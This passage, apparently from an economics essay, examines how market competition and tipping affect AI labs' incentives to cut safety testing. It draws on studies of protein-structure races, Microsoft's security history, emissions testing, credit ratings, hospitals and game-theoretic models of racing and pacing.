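A less obvious difference is that a firm able to cut its price has less use for other ways of attracting buyers. Suppose a shortcut makes a firm's product worth 0.10 more to the next buyer in the market in the table. If its rival's price stays the same, the firm can charge 0.10 more and keep the same chance of making the sale. The shortcut is therefore worth 0.10 multiplied by that chance, which is 0.05 when the firms are level, almost 0.10 for the leader in the price war and 0.08 for the survivor after its rival has left.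 Over the same period, the future profit at stake in each sale falls from 46.8 to 1.5, but the value of the shortcut doesn't fall with it. Level firms have already cut their prices until a further cut isn't worth making, and the shortcut only saves them a little of that discount.

Now suppose that prices can't go below zero. Only the opening price changes, rising to zero, because every later price in this equilibrium is already above zero. Each of the level firms would now gain 36.8 by making the first sale (the 46.8 at stake less the 10 it costs to make the unit), and neither can cut its price further. The same shortcut would raise a firm's chance of making the sale from 50 to 52.5 per cent. That is worth 0.92, about 18 times as much as before, so the shortcut's value again peaks at the first sale, far above its value at any later stage.

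This calculation is an inference from the published model, but it identifies a condition that the argument about AI safety needs. A price war is a reason to expect safety cuts only if firms can't compete for the lead through price alone. They may have no room left to cut prices, perhaps because they already give a version of the product away. Or cutting safety work may give a firm an advantage that a discount can't. For example, a firm that reached the first buyer before its rival had anything to sell would take the lead without needing a discount.

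### Evidence from a race among scientists

The best direct evidence that racing makes people work less carefully comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish gets more credit than the second. The usual method is to grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and fit a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystals or the model generally gives a better result, so each team has to choose between improving its work and trying to publish first.

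Researchers submit their protein structures to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which makes quality unusually easy to measure. Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's scores into one index: the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the model fits data that the scientist had set aside, and the share of the molecule with implausible bond angles. The archive calculates or checks the scores itself, so scientists can't inflate them. The scores also don't depend on how interesting the protein is.

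To find out which projects had the most at stake, Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure. They used only facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

Two teams raced for the same structure in about 6 per cent of the less promising projects, and the share was about 4 percentage points higher among the more promising ones. Teams also finished the more promising projects about two and a half months sooner, counting from when they collected the X-ray data. The quality of those projects was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move a project from the middle of a bell curve to roughly the bottom quarter. Hill and Stein found a similar pattern when they compared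 projects led by the same scientist, so the difference isn't simply due to careless scientists choosing important proteins.

Important proteins might be harder to solve, and that alone would lower the scores. Adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced the gap by only about a tenth. As a stronger check, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have less reason to race, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists. If difficulty explained the whole gap, the quality of these groups' structures should fall just as steeply on promising projects.

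The quality of the structural-genomics groups' work also fell as proteins became more promising, but less steeply. The extra decline among ordinary scientists was about 0.4 standard deviations, which is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. They consider it conservative because the structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about coming first. On the least promising proteins, where there was little to race for, both groups did work of similar quality. On the most promising ones, the ordinary scientists spent less time than usual and the structural-genomics groups spent slightly more.

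The structural-genomics groups finished more than a year sooner on average, and their work was no worse for the speed. They were faster partly because they seldom stopped to write a paper. A short gap between two AI releases is therefore not proof that a lab cut corners.

Hill and Stein also surveyed scientists in several fields, randomly varying how competitive an imaginary project seemed. Scientists who believed the project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Their answers concern a hypothetical project, but doing fewer checks is more like skipping a safety test than producing a blurred image of a protein is.

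Hill and Stein's study measures how much was at stake and how likely a rival was, but not how close a race was to its end. In their model, scientists choose how long to work without seeing their rivals' progress or knowing who is ahead, so the pressure is no greater at one stage of the race than at another. The study supports the claim that a larger prize leads to more corner-cutting, but it doesn't test whether corner-cutting peaks near the end of a race. Testing that would require following the same teams as their race drew to a close and recording when they dropped their checks.

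The harm is also easier to repair than an AI accident might be, because a dangerous model may do damage that rerunning a test can't undo. Later teams usually produced better versions of the poor structures, at a total cost that Hill and Stein estimate at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

Scientists working out protein structures rushed to publish first even though their contest was not winner-take-most. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish their own, though the winners received more attention. AI labs might likewise rush in a market that never tips, even if the losers keep a substantial share.

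## What happens to safety after a market has tipped

A firm that has clearly won its market gains little from another shortcut. In the closing-contest illustration, a firm 3 units ahead with one month left gains about 0.1 by skipping the safety test, compared with 10.0 when the firms are level. Similarly, in Besanko and colleagues' price war, far less profit depends on each sale once the rival has left.

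The risk of an accident that destroys the prize should also restrain the winner more than it restrained the level firms, because the winner has more to lose. If the prize is worth 100, a 5 per cent risk of destroying it means the winner loses 5 on average, while two level firms, each with an even chance of winning, lose only 2.5 each.

That restraint works only if the winner bears the losses from its accidents. Customers with high switching costs may stay after a bad failure, and most of the harm may fall on outsiders. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives an example from banking. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, so banks had good reason to protect their systems. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks became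 careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to take notice. American banks suffered much less fraud, although they spent less on security. A dominant firm that can pass its losses on, as the British banks could, may be no more careful after winning than before.

### The quiet life

In 1935 the British economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life" (quoted by Ennis in an article on hospitals). He thought a monopolist may not bother to pursue the last bit of profit, because doing so has "subjective costs".

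Suppose a monopolist could earn 100 a year by pushing hard and 90 by easing off. It can afford to give up that 10, which is its slack, and still do very well. A firm with close rivals might earn only 5 by pushing hard, so easing off by the same amount would leave it losing 5 a year, and it would eventually close.

It could spend the 10 on longer testing. A lab with enough slack could even pause until its rivals came closer. But testing is hard work, and there is more to do if a red team finds a serious fault, so managers who want a quiet life may prefer not to look for one.

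Economists have tested Hicks's idea of the "quiet life" on banks. Berger and Hannan, in *The Efficiency Cost of Market Power in the Banking Industry*, asked whether banks with market power let their costs rise instead of taking all the benefit as profit. They also considered managers who spend the firm's money on things they like. At an AI company, that could include a large safety team if the managers cared about safety. A British government *Literature review* on banking counts Berger and Hannan's work as evidence for the quiet life.

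*Enjoying the Quiet Life Under Deregulation* (Koetter et al., 2012) tested the "quiet life" hypothesis, that firms with market power become less efficient, on American commercial banks. Banks with market power seem to have passed up profit without running up needless costs. A lab that delayed a launch would also be passing up profit. However, the study concerns efficiency, and banks that pass up profit may do nothing useful with the freedom.

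### Replacing a product and defending it

Slack also depends on how much the winner wants to launch its next product. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a secure monopolist has less reason to innovate than a competitive firm. Gilbert (2006) explains the reasoning in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation. A monopolist that launches a better product loses the profit from its old one, so it gains only the difference between the two profits. Economists call this the replacement effect.

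Suppose the winner earns 100 a year now and would earn 110 with a new product. If nobody else can launch that product, the winner gains 10 a year by launching it. A newcomer that launched it in competition with the old product might earn 45 a year, all of it a gain because the newcomer has no existing profit to lose. Ten weeks of extra testing would therefore cost the winner about 2 in delayed profit and the newcomer about 9.

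The replacement effect can also work against safety. A firm that already has nearly all the customers gains little by developing a safer product, because most of those customers would have bought the old one.

Arrow assumed that the monopolist faced no competition, even in the new product. Gilbert and Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. Suppose the newcomer's launch would cut the winner's profit from 100 to 30. If one of the two firms is sure to launch, being the one to do so is worth 80 to the winner (110 instead of 30) and 45 to the newcomer. The winner has more at stake because competition would shrink total profit from 110 to 75. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the firm that spends the most on research always gets the patent, so the monopolist outspends the newcomer and keeps its monopoly.

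One formula combines the two arguments. If *p* is the chance that the newcomer will launch the product when the winner doesn't, launching is worth 10 + 70*p* to the winner. That value is 17 at a 10 per cent chance of entry and 73 at 90 per cent. It exceeds the 45 that launching is worth to the newcomer once the chance of entry passes one half. If a safety test reduced the winner's chance of launching by 2 percentage points, the pressure on the test would range from 0.2 with no threat of entry to 1.6 with certain entry. A winner that expects a challenger may therefore have little slack, whatever its market share.

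The result changes if the new product would make the old one worthless. Launching it would then be worth 110 to a newcomer but only 10 + 100*p* to the incumbent, which is less unless entry is certain. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) modelled research with uncertain success and found that the incumbent invests less than the challenger. Gilbert points out that the incumbent can still invest more than twice as much as the challenger when the old product remains a close substitute for the new one.

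Salant (1982) raised a different objection in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. If firms can sell patents to each other, newcomers that are better at research always win the patent race, and the monopolist has no reason to outspend them.

A monopolist that rushes to invent something may not rush to release it. Norbäck and Persson (2020) note that in Gilbert and Newbery's work, an incumbent may patent an invention purely to keep others out and then leave it unused. By analogy, a dominant lab might train a new model quickly to stay ahead, then take its time testing it before release. That would protect customers, but it wouldn't guard against dangers inside the lab, such as theft of the model.

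### Software security and the browser contest

Anderson applied the economics of tipping to software, where entering a market quickly is extremely important. He argued that the attitude people associated with Microsoft, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", was perfectly rational in many such markets.

Software companies win partly by attracting developers, and strict security makes developers' work harder. Leaving security out could therefore help a firm gain a lead even when it didn't speed up the launch. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications either ran with administrator privileges or needed equally dangerous ones, so the controls often made no difference.

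Microsoft entered the web browser market late, when Netscape's Navigator was the leading browser. According to *Trustworthy Computing Ten Years On* (2012), an insider's recollection, Bill Gates told the whole company in a memo on 7 December 1995 that it had come late to the internet and would now put all its energy into it. Microsoft gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, which had overtaken Navigator by the end of the decade. Because the browser was already free, Microsoft had to attract users in ways other than price, and shortcuts are most valuable in that situation.

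Winning a market does not seem to be enough to make a firm spend on security, since Microsoft did not change as soon as it won the desktop. The PC had already pushed Apple's Mac out of most markets when Microsoft released Windows 98 with so little protection, but the company was still competing over browsers.

Microsoft changed its policy on 15 January 2002, when Gates sent all employees a memo entitled "Trustworthy computing". In the text, which Microsoft has published, he calls this work the company's highest priority. The Register quoted his instruction that, given a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security".

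Microsoft backed the memo with staff time. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a lecture slide that cites *The New York Times*, records a plan for 7,000 programmers to stop development for February 2002 and take security training. In April, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2002) wrote that the initiative might delay the next round of products. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10* names the Security Development Lifecycle as the most visible result. This procedure is meant to catch security problems early in development, so that programmers don't have to add protection at the end.

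### Why the change came in 2002

Slack may help explain how Microsoft was able to pause so many programmers' work for a month. That would have been much harder for a firm in a close contest. But slack doesn't explain why the company acted in 2002, and there are several other explanations.

Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* says that Gates sent the memo because of Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You", malicious programs that attacked Microsoft's software and spread from computer to computer. The dates fit, since "I Love You" spread in 2000 and the other two in 2001. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the initiative as Microsoft's third on security within a year, so the company had begun to respond before the memo. Gates also attended a two-hour meeting on security flaws in December 2001, as one of the presenters recalls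 in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022).

Complaints about Microsoft's security had been building for years. The Register credited "years of grinding public humiliation" for a simple change that stopped malicious programs from launching automatically in Outlook, Microsoft's email software. CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* reports that Microsoft usually defended itself by saying that popular software attracts attackers and that very tight security makes software harder to use. If popularity did attract attackers, winning the market increased both the need for security and the money available for it.

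Microsoft was also facing new competition as it prepared to launch .NET, a set of tools and services for building software that works over the internet. Gates wrote in the memo that people would be unwilling or unable to use the company's other work unless .NET was trustworthy. *Gates: Security Over Features* (Fisher, 2002) described the campaign as an attempt to repair the company's reputation before the launch. On this explanation, Microsoft took security seriously because it was competing again for customers who cared about security.

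Litigation is a weaker explanation. The US government had sued Microsoft in 1998 over its treatment of competitors, and the case was still in court when Gates wrote. Microsoft may have wanted public goodwill, but a case about competition gave it no direct reason to fix security flaws.

The worms and the .NET launch explain the date better than the end of the browser contest does. Slack may also have contributed, if the attacks gave Microsoft a reason to act and its dominance gave it the time. Separating these explanations would require comparing Microsoft with other companies, such as one that suffered similar attacks while still in a close contest.

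Microsoft's case shows that a dominant firm can move staff from features to security, though it may wait years after winning the market to do so. We can't tell from the case how much safer the software became, and Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned at the time that progress towards trustworthiness is hard to measure. Five years after the memo, Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote that software firms had better tools than ten years earlier but still had little economic incentive to use them for security (quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007).

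### Where the slack can go

Design choices made while companies compete for a market can be hard to reverse. Once thousands of Windows applications relied on administrator powers, restricting those powers risked breaking those applications and making Microsoft less appealing. Anderson mentions a technical remedy: keeping the security-critical part of a system small enough for engineers to find its bugs. He thought it unlikely to arrive soon, because it would make applications harder to develop. The company that wins the market can therefore have plenty of money for safety and still leave the most important flaws unfixed.

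A dominant firm may also use its profits to compete for another market, and take risks with security there. In 2001 Anderson described Microsoft's Passport, a service that let people use one login for many websites, as an attempt to control the markets for web servers and for information about purchases. Each website that joined would make the network more valuable to the rest. Passport already had 40 million users, but it had serious weaknesses: Microsoft stored all the users' credit card details, which created a huge target, and anyone who stole a user's cookie file could impersonate that user.

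Fear of the next entrant can have the same effect within a single market, as in Gilbert and Newbery's model. The winner only has to believe the threat is real. Leads in AI have tended to be short, so a lab might reasonably treat a large market share as temporary.

Investors may also want the winner's profit. In Farrell and Klemperer's two-period example, the winner's later profit of almost $3 only repays its first-period loss, so if the firm spent that profit on safety, it would lose money overall. Because the loss has already happened, managers could still choose to spend more on safety, but the investors who funded the loss would have a reason to object.

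Pressure on the losers may last longer than pressure on the winner. Some will leave, which removes their products from the market. Others will try to catch up. In one model Gilbert describes, a leader relies on the knowledge it has already built up and cuts research spending, while the follower spends more. Liu's work on players who gamble when they are losing badly suggests that some followers would also take safety risks. A follower has fewer customers to harm, but a single misuse of its model could still hurt people who never bought it.

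### Harm that a later repair can't undo

A firm that plans to fix a fault later assumes that the fault won't do serious harm before the repair. Suppose a firm launches a product with a fault that causes its users 1 unit of harm a month. The total harm is 6 units if the firm repairs the fault after six months, but only 2 if it has the slack to finish in two. Now suppose the fault instead has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in the first month, with 5,000 units of harm. The expected harm for that month is 50 units, and a later repair can't reduce it.

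Repairing a product also does not undo the damage it has done. An update can close the security hole that let thieves steal data, and a bank can issue new cards if card details were taken, but nobody can make stolen medical records private again.

Faults are hard to find even when they can be repaired. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one bug that the defender has missed, and can expect to find one bug a year by testing for 1,000 hours. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only about 1 per cent. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, ten times what his figures imply.) The defender's odds improve if one repair removes many bugs at once, as a new compiler, the program that turns code into working software,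 might do.

AI products can cause both kinds of harm. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the lab can correct the model on its own servers, and customers can often amend their tax returns. If a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. It also can't take back instructions that have already helped someone build a biological weapon. A lab that launches a model without testing whether it can give such help, and runs the test only after winning the market, may discover the danger too late to prevent the harm.

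## Steady pressure under continuing rivalry

In a market that no firm ever comes to dominate, a firm wins some customers with a release, its rivals bring out something comparable, and within months they are all deciding again how much testing to do before their next release.

Suppose a lab earns $10 a month from each customer, and launching a week earlier would win it 20,000 customers who stay for six months. Launching early is worth $1.2 million if customers don't care how the lab saved the time. If 30,000 customers stayed away for six months because they learned that the lab had skipped a week of safety tests, launching early would cost it $600,000 overall. If instead another 10,000 customers signed up for six months because they preferred a model with fewer safeguards, the lab would gain $1.8 million.

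Close rivals make all of these numbers larger, because customers with alternatives act more readily on what they like and dislike. Continuing rivalry can therefore raise or lower safety, and economists have found examples of both.

### Car owners who want to pass

New York State licenses private garages to check that cars' emission controls work. The state sets the price, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't attract customers by charging less. Most owners just want their car to pass, and the pollution from a car that should have failed harms other people. A garage also hopes to keep the owner's repair business, which can be worth far more than the test. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

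Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, used the results of 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and adjusted for the neighborhood and each car's model, age and mileage. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because the average pass rate was 93 per cent, this amounts to a little over 1 per cent of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six rivals.

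The 442 facilities that belonged to organisations such as city governments and universities tested only their own vehicles, so they had no customers to lose. They were no more lenient when other garages were close by, which is evidence against innocent explanations, such as better repairs, for garages in busy areas passing more cars.

A difference in the testing rules provides stronger evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks, and the car fails if too many are incomplete. The rules allow two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so the trick works better on older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones.

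Rivalry affected new garages most. Each extra rival raised their pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, roughly four times the increase at established garages. New garages had few regular customers and couldn't offer an introductory price, and 40 per cent of them closed within a year. A new AI company in a crowded market might be under similar pressure, even if the large labs were not.

Bennett and colleagues compared garages in different places rather than at different dates, so their study can't show that the pressure was steady over time. But it shows that firms will cut corners to win repeat business even when they have no prospect of dominating the market.

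### Borrowers who pay for their own ratings

A credit rating is an agency's published judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Borrowers want high ratings, even inaccurate ones, because high ratings let them borrow more cheaply.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the credit rating business, but then a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn (2011) could examine what happened to the two older agencies' ratings as competition increased, in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*

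Their ratings became more generous. When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points, the average rise in ratings was equivalent to moving about one firm in five up a step on the scale, or one in nine after adjusting for lasting differences between firms and for changes in their finances. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, firms that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as sound, compared with 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

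Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely explanation. It may take ten years or more to find out whether a bond's rating was right, so an agency that inflates a rating profits now, and any harm to it comes later. Agencies resist inflating ratings because they expect a good reputation to bring future profit. New competition reduces that future profit, which gives them less reason to protect their reputation.

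In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the finding. They allowed for hidden differences between industries that might affect both Fitch's growth and the ratings, and found no relation between Fitch's growth and the ratings. Becker and Milbourn had anticipated this kind of objection. In one test, they replaced Fitch's actual share with a prediction based only on its 1995 share, which later events in an industry could not have influenced. The disagreement still makes the ratings study weaker evidence than the emissions study, which could identify the trick mechanics were using.

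Competition can have a better effect on financial advice when the people who rely on it pay for it. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that competition had positive effects among stock analysts. The investors who use analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly and soon learn whether a short-term forecast was right.

### Hospitals that compete for patients

In 2006 the English government introduced reforms to make public hospitals compete. According to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, hospitals began to receive a fixed price for each treatment, and every patient got a choice of five hospitals, along with information about quality of care and waiting times. Until then, local agencies had bargained with hospitals over prices, and doctors had referred patients to whatever was available.

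In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010) studied 162 hospitals, each with about 68,000 discharges a year. They compared how results changed after the reform at hospitals in places where patients had realistic alternatives and at hospitals with few rivals within reach. Patients in the more competitive areas became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

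An earlier attempt at competition in the same health service, in the 1990s, went badly. Hospitals competed mainly on price, and there was little information about the quality of their care. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, found that more competition in that period was associated with higher death rates after heart attacks, but also with shorter waiting times, which buyers could see much more easily.

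The fixed price may have contributed to the better result after 2006, because it removed the reward for doing the work more cheaply. But emissions tests also had a fixed price, and rivalry lowered their standards. When the price is fixed, suppliers compete on whatever else buyers notice and want. Patients want to survive, and they bear the harm if they choose badly. Car owners want a pass and borrowers want a high rating, but most of the harm from a bad test or rating falls on others. Rivalry therefore tends to raise safety when the people who choose the supplier can see how safe it is and care about it. If either condition is missing, rivalry is likely to lower safety.

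### Which kind of market AI safety is in

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). If buyers know how safe each product is, they will avoid the dangerous ones or pay less for them. An unsafe release can also damage a company's reputation, bring lawsuits and provoke strict regulation. A company that plans to stay in business for a long time therefore has commercial reasons to be careful.

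They doubted that these rewards would be strong enough. Users of AI cannot check a model's safety, just as passengers cannot check the software that flies an aircraft, and a company may not have to pay for the harm it does to outsiders.

The two conditions hold for some kinds of AI safety work but not others. A model that invents legal cases or leaks a client's documents harms the buyer, who may well find out. Rivalry over this kind of reliability should resemble competition between English hospitals after 2006, at least among business customers who test before they buy. A model that helps a stranger break into a power company harms people who didn't buy it. Its users lose nothing directly, and some may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. By inference from other industries, most catastrophic risks resemble car emissions, and continuing rivalry would reduce the work that prevents them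 even as chatbots became more accurate.

Publishing test results would help only with the kinds of safety that buyers already want. Car owners in New York, for example, knew exactly what they were getting, so they would have learned nothing from published results.

Askell and colleagues also considered a race with no finish line, in which companies try to stay ahead indefinitely. They expected companies in such a race to still have an incentive to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small. Their analysis assumes that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better by learning from the leader's research and mistakes. They also cite work suggesting that one company tends to end up dominating such races, so a market that looks divided today may not stay that way.

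### Why rivals who keep meeting may hold back

Firms that compete repeatedly can restrain each other in a way that firms competing only once can't. Suppose two labs each decide, before every release, whether to run a long safety test. If both run it, each earns 10. If only one skips it, that lab earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both skip it, each earns 7. In a single round, a lab earns more by skipping the test, whatever its rival does.

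Now suppose the releases continue indefinitely and each lab runs the test as long as the other does. If either lab skips it once, both skip it from then on. A lab that skips the test first gains 4 now and loses 3 on every later release. If it values each release at 90 per cent of the one before, those later losses are worth 27, so it keeps testing. It would skip the test only if it valued each release at less than about 57 per cent of the one before.

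Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make this kind of cooperation easier. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot if all of them cooperate, lose a lot if none of them do, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by cheating. In the example, if a lab gained 1 from cheating instead of 4, even fairly impatient labs would keep testing.

If both labs know which release will be the last, the arrangement breaks down. Skipping the test on the last release can't change how the other lab behaves later, so both skip it. Since both will skip that test whatever happens earlier, neither has anything to lose by skipping the test on the release before it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier release, back to the first.

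A market that is about to tip creates a similar problem even if nobody knows the date. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the market will tip before the next release, ending the rivalry. The losses from breaking the pattern are now worth only about 3.5, less than the 4 that a lab gains by skipping the test, even before counting the prize for winning. Restraint that had lasted for years could end when the labs began to expect a winner, adding to the peak in pressure before tipping.

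Repeated competition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. New York's garages competed with their neighbors for years and still passed cars that should have failed. Mutual restraint works only if firms can tell when a rival has broken it, and a garage can't easily see that its neighbor has cheated.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which appeared the same month, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh worked out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

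In the model, each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0, a complete pause, to 1, the maximum. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle, and it advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur, stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

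The firms earn money continuously, and there is no final prize. A firm's profit grows by a proportion *α* for each unit of capability it adds and shrinks by a smaller proportion *β* for each unit its rival adds.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two equilibria. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level at the safety threshold advance together, only as fast as the threshold moves. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race a little further, but then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up.

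Which equilibrium is possible depends on how the hazard compares with two amounts of profit growth. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If one firm slows down while the other races, the slower firm gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. This amount is larger because its rival's progress hurts it either way. The table shows both comparisons, with an example in which *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half. When the hazard isn't constant, the model uses the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

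| Hazard | In the example | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two amounts | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing only |

When the hazard is low, both firms would rather both race than both slow down, so neither has a reason to agree to slow down. When the hazard is high, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't, because the leader's own progress creates the danger.

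The middle range is where firms can be trapped into racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. For firms that start level at the threshold, all future profit is worth 0.40 times the current annual rate if both pace, but only 0.34 times if both race. Both would gain from slowing down together. But if a leader slows down until its rival catches up and the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with slightly less than if it had raced from the start (0.340 compared with 0.345). Each firm's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

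Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. When the hazard rises with the gap, patience also makes pacing easier to sustain, because the worst danger comes later in the race and patient firms give it more weight.

The leader's pause is surprising because it gives up a lead that firms in a winner-take-most contest would fight to keep. The leader is willing to pause because it expects its rival to slow down too once they are level. In this pacing equilibrium, losing the lead brings joint restraint, whereas under Anthropic's rule, described earlier, losing a significant lead would allow the company to end a delay. If safety is far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and staying exposed to disaster in the meantime.

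Firms can also hold each other to the slower pace by threatening, as in the testing example, to race permanently after any departure. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for hazards that never exceed the upper amount in the table, this threat works only when both firms would do at least as well by pacing as by racing. The threat can't sustain an agreement when the danger is too small for the firms to care about.

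### Hidden progress and other limits

Secret development makes cheating more tempting, but how much this matters depends on the hazard. When the hazard is low, pacing is impossible however short the delay between building a model and releasing it, and when the hazard is high, pacing survives any delay. In the middle range, pacing breaks down once the delay exceeds a certain length.

If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, their formula implies that pacing in the table's example can last with a delay of up to 0.61 time units at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. One time unit is how long a firm at full speed takes to add one unit of capability. Firms that think the danger is moderate therefore need to see each other's work almost immediately. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

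The most important assumption is that disaster ends both firms' profits. A lab whose model helped criminals steal from pensioners might lose very little, and its rival might even gain some of its customers. For harms like that, the hazard that matters to the firms is close to zero however much outsiders suffer, so the firms are in the range where only racing is possible. If firms cared about outsiders' losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

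The model also links risk only to the more advanced firm. In it, a follower racing to catch up adds no danger, but a real follower might release a weaker AI system with hardly any safeguards. The firms choose only their speed and can't make safety advance faster, so the model covers labs that slow down development but not a lab that keeps developing at full speed and cuts its testing. It also includes only two firms, and an agreement would probably be harder to maintain among several.

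### Adding up the risk

Steady pressure can create more total risk than a short peak, even if no single release looks alarming. Suppose a lab in a divided market makes 20 releases over five years, and its shortcuts add a 1 per cent chance of disaster to each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

A second lab, in a market that tips, also makes 20 releases. It rushes three of them just before the market tips, with a 4 per cent risk each, and tests the other 17 well enough to cut the risk to 0.1 per cent each. Its total risk is 13 per cent. That total would match the first lab's if each rushed release carried a risk of about 6 per cent.

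The comparison depends heavily on what the second lab does when it isn't rushing. If its other 17 releases carried a risk of 0.5 per cent each, its total would be 19 per cent, slightly higher than the first lab's. A short peak of pressure can therefore lose its safety advantage if the winner never restores its safety work.

A divided market also has more labs making releases. Three labs like the first would together face a 45 per cent chance of at least one disaster. If three labs each rushed three releases before a market tipped, and only the winner went on to make the other 17, the chance would be 32 per cent.

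These figures hold the risk of each release constant, which may be too optimistic if capabilities improve faster than safety. When both firms race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the more advanced one moves steadily further above the safety threshold. If the hazard rises in proportion to that distance, a race that starts at the threshold and lasts twice as long brings four times the total exposure, even if the pressure to race stays the same.

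## How rivals' distance and shared catastrophe risk change the temptation

Shared catastrophe risk is the chance of a disaster that harms every firm, whichever firm causes it. When firms earn profits continuously, this risk can give a leader reason to wait for its rival, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In a race for a single prize, a leader that waits may lose the prize, so the risk has to be greater to justify waiting. How much greater depends on how far apart the rivals are and how much a small advantage matters.

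### When the best performer always wins

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the best performance builds the system, which works safely with a probability equal to that team's safety level. Otherwise, a disaster ruins everyone.

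A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely and 0 after a disaster. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe win.

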